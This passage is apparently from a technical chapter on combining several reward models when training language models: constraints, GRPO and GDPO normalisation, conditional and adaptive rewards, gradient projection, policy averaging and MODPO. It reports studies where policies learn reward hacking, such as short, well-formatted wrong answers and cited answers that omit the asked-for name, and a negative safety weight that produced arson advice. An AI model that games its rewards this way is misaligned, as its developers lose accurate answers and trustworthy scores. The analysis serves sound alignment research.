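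A developer can also reverse the roles and maximise safety with a floor on helpfulness, which guards against a policy that refuses everything. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) tried this on publicly available safety data, with the policy choosing between two candidate responses to each prompt. The starting policy's average helpfulness was 0.24 points below the floor. After training, it fell just short of the floor on the training prompts and met it on new ones, and the safety score had risen by 0.3 points. The scores came from learned reward models, and choosing between two responses is much easier than writing one.

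A policy that meets a constraint on a sample of prompts may not meet it in general. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that it will, and builds on Safe RLHF to provide that guarantee. The guarantee covers the cost model's scores, but people may judge the responses differently.

### Choosing a rule

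The log-sigmoid method is the natural choice when each quality has a reward model trained on preference pairs and the starting policy can supply a reasonable reference. It scores each response separately and has no weights to tune. It is a poor fit for a quality that should keep improving without limit, because the reward for that quality levels off soon after its score passes the reference. Taking the minimum score requires no assumption about independence, but the scores must be comparable, and the reward can change abruptly when a different quality becomes the weakest.

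A switch suits a fault that makes everything else irrelevant, such as instructions for a weapon, if a reward model can detect the fault reliably. A constraint is best when the requirement is a rate, such as allowing no more than 1% of summaries to contain an unsupported claim. The developer should first check that the policy can reach the target. If it can't, the multiplier keeps rising until the other qualities have almost no influence on training.

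All these rules give each reward model something close to a veto, so a faulty model does more damage than it would in a sum. Suppose a factuality model wrongly scores an accurate paraphrase three points below the reference. In an equally weighted sum, three extra points for completeness would make up for the error. Under the log-sigmoid method, the summary's chance of being good on both factuality and completeness could never exceed 5%, and the policy would learn to avoid paraphrasing. As with an ensemble, people should judge a sample of the responses that only one model scores low. If most of these are sound, that model needs fixing before any rule gives it a veto.

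## Combining rewards inside the policy update

Weighted sums, minimum rules and constraints all give the training algorithm a single reward for each response. The algorithm converts that reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the response scored than expected. It then converts the advantages into a gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters. A developer can therefore combine reward models by adding their rewards, their advantages or their gradients. The choice matters because many current algorithms rescale rewards differently for each prompt, so adding the rewards before rescaling gives a different result from adding them afterwards. If each step only multiplied its input by a fixed number, all three methods would give the same result.

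### Advantages within a group

PPO trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares responses with one another instead. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, typically between 4 and 16, and the advantage of response $j$ is

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

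where $R_j$ is its combined reward and std is the standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable, and a larger advantage has a stronger effect. Subtracting the mean removes the arbitrary constant that a Bradley-Terry model leaves in its scores for each prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every prompt a similar influence on training, but it also removes information about how large the differences between the responses were.

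*GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, illustrates the loss of information with two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, and two responses to a prompt. If one response satisfies neither reward and the other satisfies one, the totals are 0 and 1, and GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the better response satisfies both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same. The policy therefore learns no more from a response that satisfies both rewards than from one that satisfies a single reward.

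The example is extreme because, with only two responses, GRPO gives the same two advantages whenever the totals differ. In a larger group, GRPO preserves the relative gaps between responses. But a group whose totals differ by hundredths of a point has as much influence on the policy update as one whose totals differ by several points.

Some developers, including DeepSeek for V3.2, leave out the division. The advantages in the example are then −0.5 and 0.5 for totals of 0 and 1, and −1 and 1 for totals of 0 and 2. But when NVIDIA's researchers tried this on a task with one reward for using the right tools and another for following a required format, the policy never learned the format.

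### Normalising each reward first

NVIDIA's method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. For reward $k$ with weight $w_k$,

$$A_{k,j} = \frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})} \qquad\qquad A_j = \sum_k w_k A_{k,j}$$

A last step subtracts the mean of $A_j$ over the whole training batch and divides by its standard deviation. This keeps the advantages at a similar size when a developer adds more rewards. Without this step, some of NVIDIA's runs failed to converge.

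The next table compares the methods on the two-response example, leaving out GDPO's batch step:

| What the two responses satisfy | Totals | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reward; one reward | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Neither reward; both rewards | 0, 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| One reward; both rewards | 1, 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| One reward; the other reward | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

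In the last row, the two rewards disagree completely and cancel out under either method. The same can happen in larger groups. When two of three responses satisfy only the first reward and the third satisfies only the second, the GDPO formula in NVIDIA's paper gives normalised values of 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second, which add up to zero for each response. The paper nevertheless claims that GDPO gives non-zero advantages in this case.

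Within each group, GDPO still uses a weighted sum. Each reward's weight is $w_k$ divided by that reward's standard deviation in the group. This corrects for differences in scale, but the sum still cannot favour a balanced response that loses under every set of weights. Suppose a group consists of the earlier summaries A, B and C, whose totals are 2.0, 2.0 and 1.8. GRPO gives C an advantage of −1.15, which strongly discourages the only summary without a serious fault. Before its batch step, GDPO gives C −0.07 and the other two 0.03 each. This is an improvement because the three are almost equal, but C still ranks last. A developer who wants C to rank first needs a non-linear rule such as the log-sigmoid method, whichever training algorithm they use.

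### Results on tools, mathematics and code

NVIDIA's researchers tested GDPO on tool use, mathematics and programming, but not on summarisation. Every reward came from a rule, such as comparing a response with the known correct answer or counting tokens.

For tool use, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters were each trained five times with GDPO and five times with GRPO. The smaller model's average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it followed the format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. With the larger model, GDPO improved on GRPO by 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in following the format.

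In the mathematics experiments, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The researchers trained three models and tested each on five benchmarks. GDPO was more accurate in 10 of the 15 comparisons, GRPO in four, and one was a tie, although the paper's abstract describes GDPO as consistently better. GDPO's policies broke the length limit less often in all 15. The largest difference in accuracy was for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME, a difficult school competition. Its accuracy fell from 29.8% to 23.1% after training with GRPO, and to 29.4% with GDPO.

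The programming test had three rewards, for passing test cases, staying within the length limit and running without errors. Pass rates were within one percentage point of each other on all four benchmarks, but GDPO's policies produced fewer errors and fewer overlong responses.

Other researchers have found mixed results when comparing GDPO with GRPO. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tool-use training and tested the models on a newer version of the same benchmark. GDPO scored higher than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter model (33.8% vs 32.6%) but lower with the 3-billion-parameter model (35.6% vs 36.3%). *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter model. GDPO produced shorter responses than GRPO (1,392 vs 1,568 tokens on average) but was less accurate (59.3% vs 60.7%).

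### When one reward is much easier to earn

Separate normalisation does not stop a policy from concentrating on the easiest reward. In NVIDIA's mathematics runs, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while correctness fell. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect, changing the share of AIME responses over the length limit by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25.

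GRPO's formula can make weights ineffective. If all the answers in a group are wrong, length is the only reward that varies, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight. But this can't fully explain why changing the weight had little effect, because the same happened with GDPO. If a policy can satisfy a reward almost perfectly, training favours doing so even when the reward is small.

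The researchers' remedy was to make the easy reward conditional on the hard one. For an easy reward $r_k$, a hard reward $r_l$ and a threshold $t$,

$$\tilde r_k = \begin{cases} r_k & \text{if } r_l \geq t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In mathematics, this means that a response earns the length reward only if its answer is correct:

| Response | Plain sum | Length reward only if correct |
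|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |

A short wrong answer no longer earns as much as a long correct one, and a policy that cannot solve a problem gains nothing by giving up quickly. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the AIME results were:

| Training | Correct answers | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
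|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, plain sum | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only GDPO combined with a conditional reward made the model both more accurate and much more concise than before training. With the condition in place, the weight on length also worked as intended, and the share of long responses rose steadily as the weight was lowered.

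The mathematics results of Fang and colleagues also support making length conditional on correctness. Their method compares lengths only among the correct answers in each group. Even a simplified version, which added the gradients for correctness and length, reached 66.0% accuracy, compared with 60.7% for GRPO on the plain sum. Its responses averaged about 2,400 tokens, longer than GRPO's but shorter than the untrained model's 3,165.

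Conditional rewards need more care with Bradley-Terry scores, which can be negative. Suppose a developer counts completeness only when factuality is at least 0. A summary that scores −1 for completeness and 0.1 for factuality has a total of −0.9. If its factuality falls to −0.1, its completeness score no longer counts and the total rises to −0.1, so the policy gets a higher reward for making the summary less factual. To prevent this, the developer can first rescale the completeness scores so that the lowest possible score is zero. The condition also protects only factuality, so it would remove summary A's reward for completeness but leave B ahead of C.

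In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) used both GDPO and a conditional reward to train models that describe images, a task closer to summarisation. Prompted language models break each description into single statements. One reward is the share of statements that are correct and refer to something a person could point to in the image. Another is the share of statements in a reference description that the new description covers. A third rewards clear, fluent language.

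Longer descriptions tend to cover more and shorter ones tend to contain fewer errors, so a policy could exploit length in either direction. The researchers therefore give the language reward only if the description's length is within set limits relative to the reference. This controls length without pulling every description towards the same word count. They report that GDPO worked better than GRPO for these continuous rewards, as it had for yes-or-no rewards.

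### Different profiles with the same total

A response's reward profile is the list of scores it receives before they are combined. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, describe how fixed weights can trap a policy in a poor profile even if every reward correctly measures the quality it is meant to measure. With equal weights, the profiles (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have the same total, so training treats them alike. The policy then improves whichever rewards are easiest to increase, and responses that could teach it the harder qualities become rare.

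They demonstrate this on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one GRPO run with equal weights, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while average accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined format and length rewards must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2. The policy had learned to write short, correctly formatted wrong answers, which earn 2 points, while a correct answer that is too long and in the wrong format earns 1.

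A fall in accuracy can perpetuate itself because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. The researchers sampled eight responses to each problem. If every response had the same 25.8% chance of being correct, 9% of groups would contain no correct answer. If that chance fell to 9.0%, 47% of groups would contain none, and the accuracy reward has no effect on training in those groups. These figures are rough because problems differ in difficulty.

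The choice of rewards probably made matters worse. The length reward started to fall at 2,800 tokens and reached zero at 3,000, where generation stopped. A response that reached that limit could not complete the required format, so it lost both the length and format rewards. With equal weights, up to two thirds of the total reward therefore depended on brevity.

Yuan and colleagues call the problem "aggregation-induced reward hacking". Unlike ordinary reward hacking, it can occur even when the individual rewards are accurate. Here the format and length rewards were accurate, but the total did not reflect the developer's priorities.

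### Citations without answers

Yuan and colleagues also trained models to answer questions from three supplied passages and cite them. One reward was for correctness, which they measured by how much of the expected answer a response contained. This is close to what other papers call completeness. The other reward was for citation quality, which depends on whether the cited passages support the response's statements. They used two datasets that call for long answers, ASQA and ELI5.

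| Model and weights | ASQA correctness | ASQA citations | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 52.1 | 57.9 | 22.2 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, fixed weights | 58.8 | 82.8 | 18.0 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, adaptive weights | 63.9 | 89.6 | 23.5 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 45.8 | 54.7 | 21.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed weights | 60.0 | 90.3 | 14.8 | 71.7 |
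| Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive weights | 66.1 | 93.8 | 65.3 | 77.0 |

On ASQA, fixed weights improved both correctness and citations. On ELI5, they improved citations but made the answers less correct. In one example of this failure, the answer was a person's name, Rob Davies, which appeared in the supplied passages. The response described the Department of Trade and Industry, cited the right passage and had support for each statement, but never gave the name.

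Adaptive weights, which change during training, scored higher on both qualities in every case. But the scores come from the same automatic measures that supplied the rewards, each result comes from a single run, and the ELI5 test set has only 200 questions. Llama's correctness score on ELI5 tripled while Qwen's barely changed, which is suspicious. The policy may have learned to satisfy the automatic check without giving more correct answers, so someone should read the answers before relying on that result.

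### Weights that follow the policy's progress

Yuan and colleagues' method, adaptive multi-reward projection, increases a reward's weight when its average is low, its scores vary widely, or it has stopped improving. It keeps running estimates of each reward's mean $\mu_i$, standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and latest change $\Delta_i$. With $\bar\mu$ for the average of the $K$ means, it calculates

$$S_i = s\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big) \qquad V_i = 1 + \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i} \qquad P_i = s(-k_p \Delta_i)$$

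$$w_i = K\,\frac{S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_j S_j V_j P_j}$$

where $s(x) = \log(1 + e^x)$, which is near zero for large negative $x$ and close to $x$ for large positive $x$. The constants $k_s$, λ and $k_p$ control how strongly the weights react, and in mathematics they were 5, 1 and 5.

Suppose three yes-or-no rewards have steady averages of 0.3 for accuracy and 0.9 each for format and length. The weights are then 2.6 for accuracy and 0.2 each for format and length. A short, well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.4 instead of 2, and a correct answer that is neither short nor well formatted earns 2.6 instead of 1. This method compares each reward with the average of all the rewards, whereas a Lagrange multiplier targets a minimum chosen by the developer.

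The results for Qwen3-4B with GRPO, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, were:

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed and equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Adaptive weights produced by far the most accurate policy but lowered the plain average of the three scores by almost nine points. Anyone who wants correct answers will prefer that policy, but if a program that reads the output fails when the format is wrong, the loss of 24 points on format could outweigh the gain in accuracy. For a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, adaptive weights raised accuracy from 15.9 to 18.6 and hardly changed the other scores.

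The comparison with equal weights also overstates the method's advantage, because few developers would value format as highly as a correct answer. In a separate run, giving accuracy a fixed weight twice that of each other reward raised accuracy from 37.5 to 45.9. Even with those weights, a short, well-formatted wrong answer gets the same total reward as a long, badly formatted correct one. Yuan and colleagues do not report results for a larger fixed weight on accuracy.

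The training algorithm also mattered. With the same fixed, equal weights, accuracy was 52.5 under GDPO and 54.3 under PPO, so much of the loss in accuracy came from using those weights with GRPO. Adaptive weights raised accuracy to 57.2 under GDPO and 57.8 under PPO. These gains are harder to interpret because accuracy under GRPO ranged from 54.5 to 60.7 depending on the adaptive method's constants, and the main results used the constants that scored best on the test benchmarks.

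### Rewards that have stopped teaching the policy anything

He et al. point out that GDPO, like other ways of standardising scores, magnifies noise once nearly every response satisfies a reward. In an example with four responses, GDPO turns a meaningless difference of 0.05 from the average into an advantage of 1.41, compared with 1.73 for a real success on the other reward.

Their method, stage-aware dynamic weighting (SAW), gives each reward a weight in proportion to its coefficient of variation over the training batch:

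$$w_k = \frac{\sigma_k/\mu_k}{\sum_l \sigma_l/\mu_l}$$

SAW weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its average. A reward that averages 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.05 has a coefficient of 0.05, while one that averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.46 has a coefficient of 1.5 and so gets almost all the weight. When SAW is combined with GDPO, GDPO divides each reward by its standard deviation within a group, and SAW multiplies it by its standard deviation over the batch. If these are similar, they largely cancel, and the combination amounts to dividing each reward by its average.

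He and colleagues tested SAW on Reddit summaries as well as tool use. Gemini 3 Flash scored each summary from 0 to 10 for quality and for conciseness, using a written rubric. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,560 posts and evaluated it on 256 others:

| Method | Quality | Conciseness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.34 | 7.35 | 14.69 |
| GRPO | 8.71 | 9.49 | 18.20 |
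| GRPO with SAW | 9.15 | 9.65 | 18.80 |
| GDPO | 9.10 | 9.70 | 18.80 |
| GDPO with SAW | 9.35 | 9.72 | 19.07 |

On this task, GDPO did better than GRPO on both qualities, and SAW improved both methods. But Gemini supplied both the training rewards and the final scores, so the policies may have learned preferences specific to Gemini. The quality score also doesn't separate completeness from factuality.

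SAW depends on where a reward's zero is. If a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 2, the coefficient of variation is 0.5. Adding 3 to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences but lowers the coefficient to 0.2. He and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest measuring scores from the lowest one in the batch, though a single unusually bad response could then change the weights. Yuan and colleagues' method also divides by the mean and compares the rewards' averages directly. A developer who uses either method with Bradley-Terry scores must first put them on a common scale with a meaningful zero.

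### Keeping the gradients separate

Objective-wise reconciled policy gradient (ORPG), the method of Fang and colleagues, calculates a separate gradient for each of the two rewards, then combines the gradients according to the angle between them.

If the gradients point in opposing directions, ORPG removes from each one the part that works against the other. Suppose the policy had only two parameters, with a completeness gradient of $g_1 = (2, 0)$ and a factuality gradient of $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Their sum is (1, 1). A small step in that direction improves completeness but leaves factuality unchanged, because $(1,1) \cdot (-1,1) = 0$. ORPG instead computes

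$$\tilde g_1 = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\, g_2 = (1, 1) \qquad\qquad \tilde g_2 = g_2 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\, g_1 = (0, 1)$$

and adds them to get (1, 2), which improves both. If one quality has priority, as correctness does over length, ORPG leaves its gradient intact and adjusts only the other.

Even when the gradients don't conflict, the larger one can dominate their sum. ORPG therefore also computes a more even combination, in which a gradient four times as long as the other counts only twice as much. It then moves the sum part of the way towards this combination without changing the update's size.

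Calculating a gradient for each reward takes more computation. In tests by He et al., a different method that uses separate gradients to set the weights made each training step about 2.6 to 2.9 times as long, whereas SAW added less than 3%.

### Tests with learned reward models

Learned reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score, so results obtained with rule-based rewards may not apply to them. Of the methods in this section, GDPO, adaptive weights and ORPG have results with learned reward models. The results for conditional rewards and SAW come from rules and prompted judges.

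Yuan and colleagues tested adaptive weights with ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Switching from fixed to adaptive weights raised the average score from 78.9 to 79.5 out of 100 for Qwen3-4B and from 81.0 to 81.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. Yuan and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to the three scores rising together, which leaves little imbalance to correct. The scores could be expected to rise together because ArmoRM computes them from shared internal features.

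Fang and colleagues used separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, trained in the manner of Safe RLHF. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model three times with each method and averaged the scores over three sets of prompts:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 |
| Separate gradients, simply added | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 |

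GDPO scored slightly better than GRPO, though for harmlessness the difference was within the variation between runs. ORPG's advantage over GRPO was much larger. Most of ORPG's improvement over simply adding the gradients came from balancing gradients that did not conflict. ORPG still scored 5.56 and 6.86 without its rule for conflicting gradients, and conflicts appeared only late in training.

Both studies scored the policies with the same reward models used to train them, and neither had people judge the responses. Fang and colleagues also trained these policies without a KL penalty, which makes over-optimisation more likely. ORPG raises the two scores faster, but some of that rise could be reward hacking.

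GDPO training steps took 3% to 4% longer than GRPO steps in He and colleagues' measurements, so a developer who already uses GRPO can run both with little extra computation per step and have people compare the responses. ORPG's extra computation is harder to justify until a similar comparison shows that people prefer its responses.

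## Setting the balance after training

With weighted sums, minimum rules and constraints, the developer has to choose the balance before training starts. If users later want fuller summaries and will accept a few more errors, the developer has to train another policy. The developer can instead train one policy for each quality and combine the policies afterwards, so that the balance can be set when someone uses the system.

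### Averaging the policies

Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train a separate policy against each reward model, starting every run from the same fine-tuned language model. They then average the policies' parameters. If $\theta_k$ stands for the parameters of the policy trained on reward $k$, the combined policy has the parameters

$$\theta = \sum_k \lambda_k \theta_k$$

where the shares $\lambda_k$ add up to one. Moving from 70% completeness policy and 30% factuality policy to an even split takes no further training, and the result is a single network of the ordinary size. Copies fine-tuned from one network usually stay close enough to average, as the reward models in *WARM* did. The method needs the same linear mode connectivity, but for every reward at once.

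For summarisation, Ramé and colleagues used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Reuters news articles and on Reddit posts. They used $R_1$ to reward completeness and $R_2$, a detector of unfaithful summaries, to reward factuality. $R_1$ is a public attempt to reproduce Stiennon and colleagues' reward model, so it was trained to predict overall preference and is not a pure measure of completeness. They describe it as focusing on completeness, which fits the strong correlation between coverage and overall quality in the original ratings.

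They also trained a series of policies on weighted sums of the two rewards and compared their front with that of the averaged policies. The measure was the area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. On the news articles, the area was 0.367 for the averaged policies and 0.340 for the weighted sums, so averaging did about 8% worse. On Reddit, the two nearly tied, at 1.176 for averaging and 1.186 for the weighted sums. All these scores come from the reward models used in training.

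Summaries of a news report from Malawi illustrate the effect of changing the balance. In the completeness policy's summary, vigilante mobs had been killing people suspected of being vampires, and the UN and the US embassy had declared no-go zones. With a 40% share for the factuality policy, the summary gave the number of deaths and kept the no-go zones. The factuality policy alone produced only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." As with Roit and colleagues' policies, a reward for factuality produced vaguer text. Individual claims can also change abruptly even when average scores change smoothly. At a 70% share, the mobs had arrested suspected vampires, and at 90% the authorities had arrested "suspected members".

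For the helpful assistant, Ramé and colleagues used prompts from Bai and colleagues' data and four public reward models. Averaging two of the policies again gave scores above the straight line between the two policies' own scores, and averaging all four equally gave a compromise between the four scores. But all four reward models score answers on adequacy, and differ mainly in architecture and training. They are closer to an ensemble than to measures of conflicting qualities, so this was an easier test than trading helpfulness against harmlessness.

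Averaging saves many more training runs as the number of qualities grows. With four qualities, testing five values for each of the three ratios takes 125 runs, whereas averaging takes four and covers every balance in between. The developer still has to generate and score some responses to choose the shares.

### Where averaging falls short

The best shares are not always equal to the weights on the rewards. Ramé and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each reward falls with the squared distance from its own best policy:

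$$r_k(\theta) = r_k(\theta_k) - \eta_k \|\theta - \theta_k\|^2$$

Setting the gradient of the weighted sum to zero gives

$$\theta = \frac{\sum_k w_k \eta_k \theta_k}{\sum_k w_k \eta_k}$$

The best policy is an average of the policies trained on each reward. Each policy's share depends on the weight given to its reward and on $\eta_k$, the sensitivity of that reward to changes in the parameters. If completeness is three times as sensitive as factuality and the two have equal weights, the completeness policy's share should be 75%. In tests on image captions, using the weights as shares came close to the best result, and so did choosing shares on validation data.

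A real reward is more sensitive to some parameters than to others, so no single share is right for the whole network. Ramé and colleagues bound the loss from using a single share with two rewards. Suppose the rewards have equal weight, and each policy beats the other by the same margin on its own reward. If the rewards' sensitivities to any parameter differ by at most a factor of 2, the loss is at most 3% of that margin. If they differ by up to a factor of 10, the loss can reach 17%.

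Averaging policies' parameters works less well when their rewards conflict, because the parameters end up further apart. When Ramé and colleagues trained an image generator on two measures of beauty and a detector of unsafe images, training on the combined reward gave better results than averaging. The detector flagged poor images less often, so its reward worked against the other two. They suggest training on the combined reward first and then specialising. In the captioning tests, the front also improved when the average included a policy trained on the equally weighted sum of the rewards.

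### The exact combination

Combining the policies' probabilities instead of their parameters gives an exact result. Suppose each policy $\pi_k$ is the optimal one for its reward $r_k$, and all the runs used the same starting policy $\pi_0$ and the same β. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$e^{r_k(x,y)/\beta} = Z_k(x)\,\frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The optimal policy for the weighted sum is proportional to $\pi_0 \, e^{\sum_k w_k r_k/\beta}$. Substituting the first expression into this one gives

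$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0 \prod_k \left(\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_0}\right)^{w_k} = \; \pi_0^{\,1 - \sum_k w_k} \prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{w_k}$$

The factors $Z_k(x)$ depend only on the prompt, so they cancel when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. If the weights add up to one, the starting policy cancels too, leaving the product of the single-reward policies, each raised to the power of its weight.

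The three summaries from earlier show how this differs from choosing between the policies at random. The starting policy writes all three equally often, and β = 1:

| Summary | Completeness policy | Factuality policy | Random choice of policy | Product, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: thorough, with an invented detail | 88% | 2% | 45% | 34% |
| B: accurate, but omits a main point | 2% | 88% | 45% | 34% |
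| C: decent on both | 11% | 11% | 11% | 31% |

The product favours C far more than a random choice does, because each policy almost rules out the other's favourite. But the product is the policy that training on the weighted sum would ideally have produced, so it has the same limits as that sum, and C still comes last.

Using the same β for every policy also matters, because rewards enter the formula as $r_k/\beta$. A policy trained with half the β of the others would count for twice its assigned weight.

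### Combining policies word by word

Nobody can rescale a product over every possible response. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, therefore combine the policies one token at a time. Given the text so far, $y_{<t}$, they choose the next token $s$ that maximises

$$\prod_k \pi_k(y_{<t}, s \mid x)^{w_k}$$

This amounts to a weighted average of the policies' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities for the next token.

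Combining policies token by token only approximates their product over whole responses, as Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) note in *PoEM*. Suppose two policies each open a summary with sentence P half the time and sentence Q half the time. After Q, both continue in the same way. After P, one policy gives a long continuation 99% probability and the other gives a short one 99% probability. With equal weights, the product over whole summaries starts with P only 17% of the time, because no summary that begins with P is likely under both policies. Combining the policies token by token would start with P half the time, because they differ only after the first sentence.

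Averaging parameters adds a second approximation. When the policies are close, the averaged network's logits are roughly the average of their logits, and exactly the average if the policies differ only in a final linear layer. But Shi and colleagues prove that averaging parameters has no general guarantee, and illustrate the problem with an attention layer, which multiplies two matrices. Reversing the sign of both matrices leaves the network's output unchanged, yet an equal average of the original and reversed matrices is zero. Policies fine-tuned from the same starting point are unlikely to differ this much.

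Shi and colleagues trained separate 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policies for quality and faithfulness in summarising Reddit posts, and compared 11 weightings of the two rewards. Combining the policies at generation time generally gave better trade-offs than averaging their parameters or training a policy on each weighted sum of the rewards. For an assistant, with equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, combining policies at generation time gave a total reward 12.8% higher than averaging parameters. Training on the weighted sum was still better at balancing harmlessness and humour.

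In theory, no combination can beat the optimal policy for a weighted sum, so the better front on Reddit is probably due to imperfect training of the weighted-sum policies. Reward models supplied the scores. The method picks tokens greedily instead of sampling them, so the researchers could not measure its KL divergence and relied on example responses to show that it stayed close to the starting policy.

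The policies can differ in size, provided they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and the other for general quality. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the combination scored 45.1 on coding, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone. With nearly equal weights, the combination scored 22.0, lower than any of the three models alone. A developer therefore has to test the balance users will get.

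Weights can be negative, which steers the combined model away from the corresponding reward. When Shi and colleagues gave a safety policy a weight of −4, the average harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the model gave enthusiastic advice on arson. If users can set the weights, the developer needs to limit the values they can choose.

Generating each token also requires running every policy. Storing each policy as a small set of changes to one shared network reduces the memory needed, but not the number of policies that must run.

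### Training for a balance without reinforcement learning

Developers can also offer several balances by using a training method that takes less compute. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extend DPO to a weighted sum of rewards. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), still needs one training run per balance, but a developer can train several policies and let users choose among them.

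DPO's expression for the reward also holds for a weighted sum:

$$\sum_j w_j r_j(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for the prompt}$$

Zhou and colleagues solve this for one reward, $r_k$, and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula for preference pairs labelled on quality $k$. Write $\Delta$ for the value of a quantity on the chosen response minus its value on the rejected one. The loss for a pair is

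$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\,\Delta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_0} \;-\; \frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{j \neq k} w_j\,\Delta r_j\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function. The first term is the same as in DPO apart from the weight, and the second is a margin supplied by the other reward models. Suppose the pairs record overall preference, the other reward is factuality, and both weights are 0.5. If the chosen response is two points more factual than the rejected one, the formula gives people's choice a probability of only 12% before the policy has moved, so training pushes strongly towards the chosen response. If it is two points less factual, the formula already gives the choice 88%, and training pushes only weakly.

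Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on Wu and colleagues' question-answering data, pairing overall preference with relevance, factuality and completeness in turn. They trained policies at four balances for each pair. In all three cases, MODPO produced a better front than reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, at similar KL divergences. The difference was clearest for relevance and factuality. They suggest that the discrete scores for these qualities make reinforcement learning noisier. Emphasising any one of the three qualities lowered overall preference only slightly.

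The reward models were trained on the same data and also scored the results. This should have favoured reinforcement learning, which maximises those scores directly, so MODPO's better front is good evidence that MODPO optimises the scores well. It is weaker evidence about what readers would prefer. The experiments never traded completeness directly against factuality.

In a safety test, pretrained reward models supplied both the preference labels and the final scores. MODPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of the rewards and better than averaging the parameters of two DPO policies.

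Training one question-answering policy took 9.4 GPU hours with MODPO and 34.0 with reinforcement learning. An averaged policy needs two reinforcement-learning runs, which together take about as many GPU hours as training seven MODPO policies. A developer who wants only a few balances may do better to train a separate MODPO policy for each.

### One policy that takes the balance as an input

A single policy can also learn to follow a balance stated in its prompt. In one version, the developer scores existing responses with each reward model, adds the scores to the prompts (for example, "completeness 4, factuality 3"), and trains the policy on the results with supervised fine-tuning. As Ghari and colleagues explain, the policy learns which responses go with which scores, and a user can ask for the scores they want.

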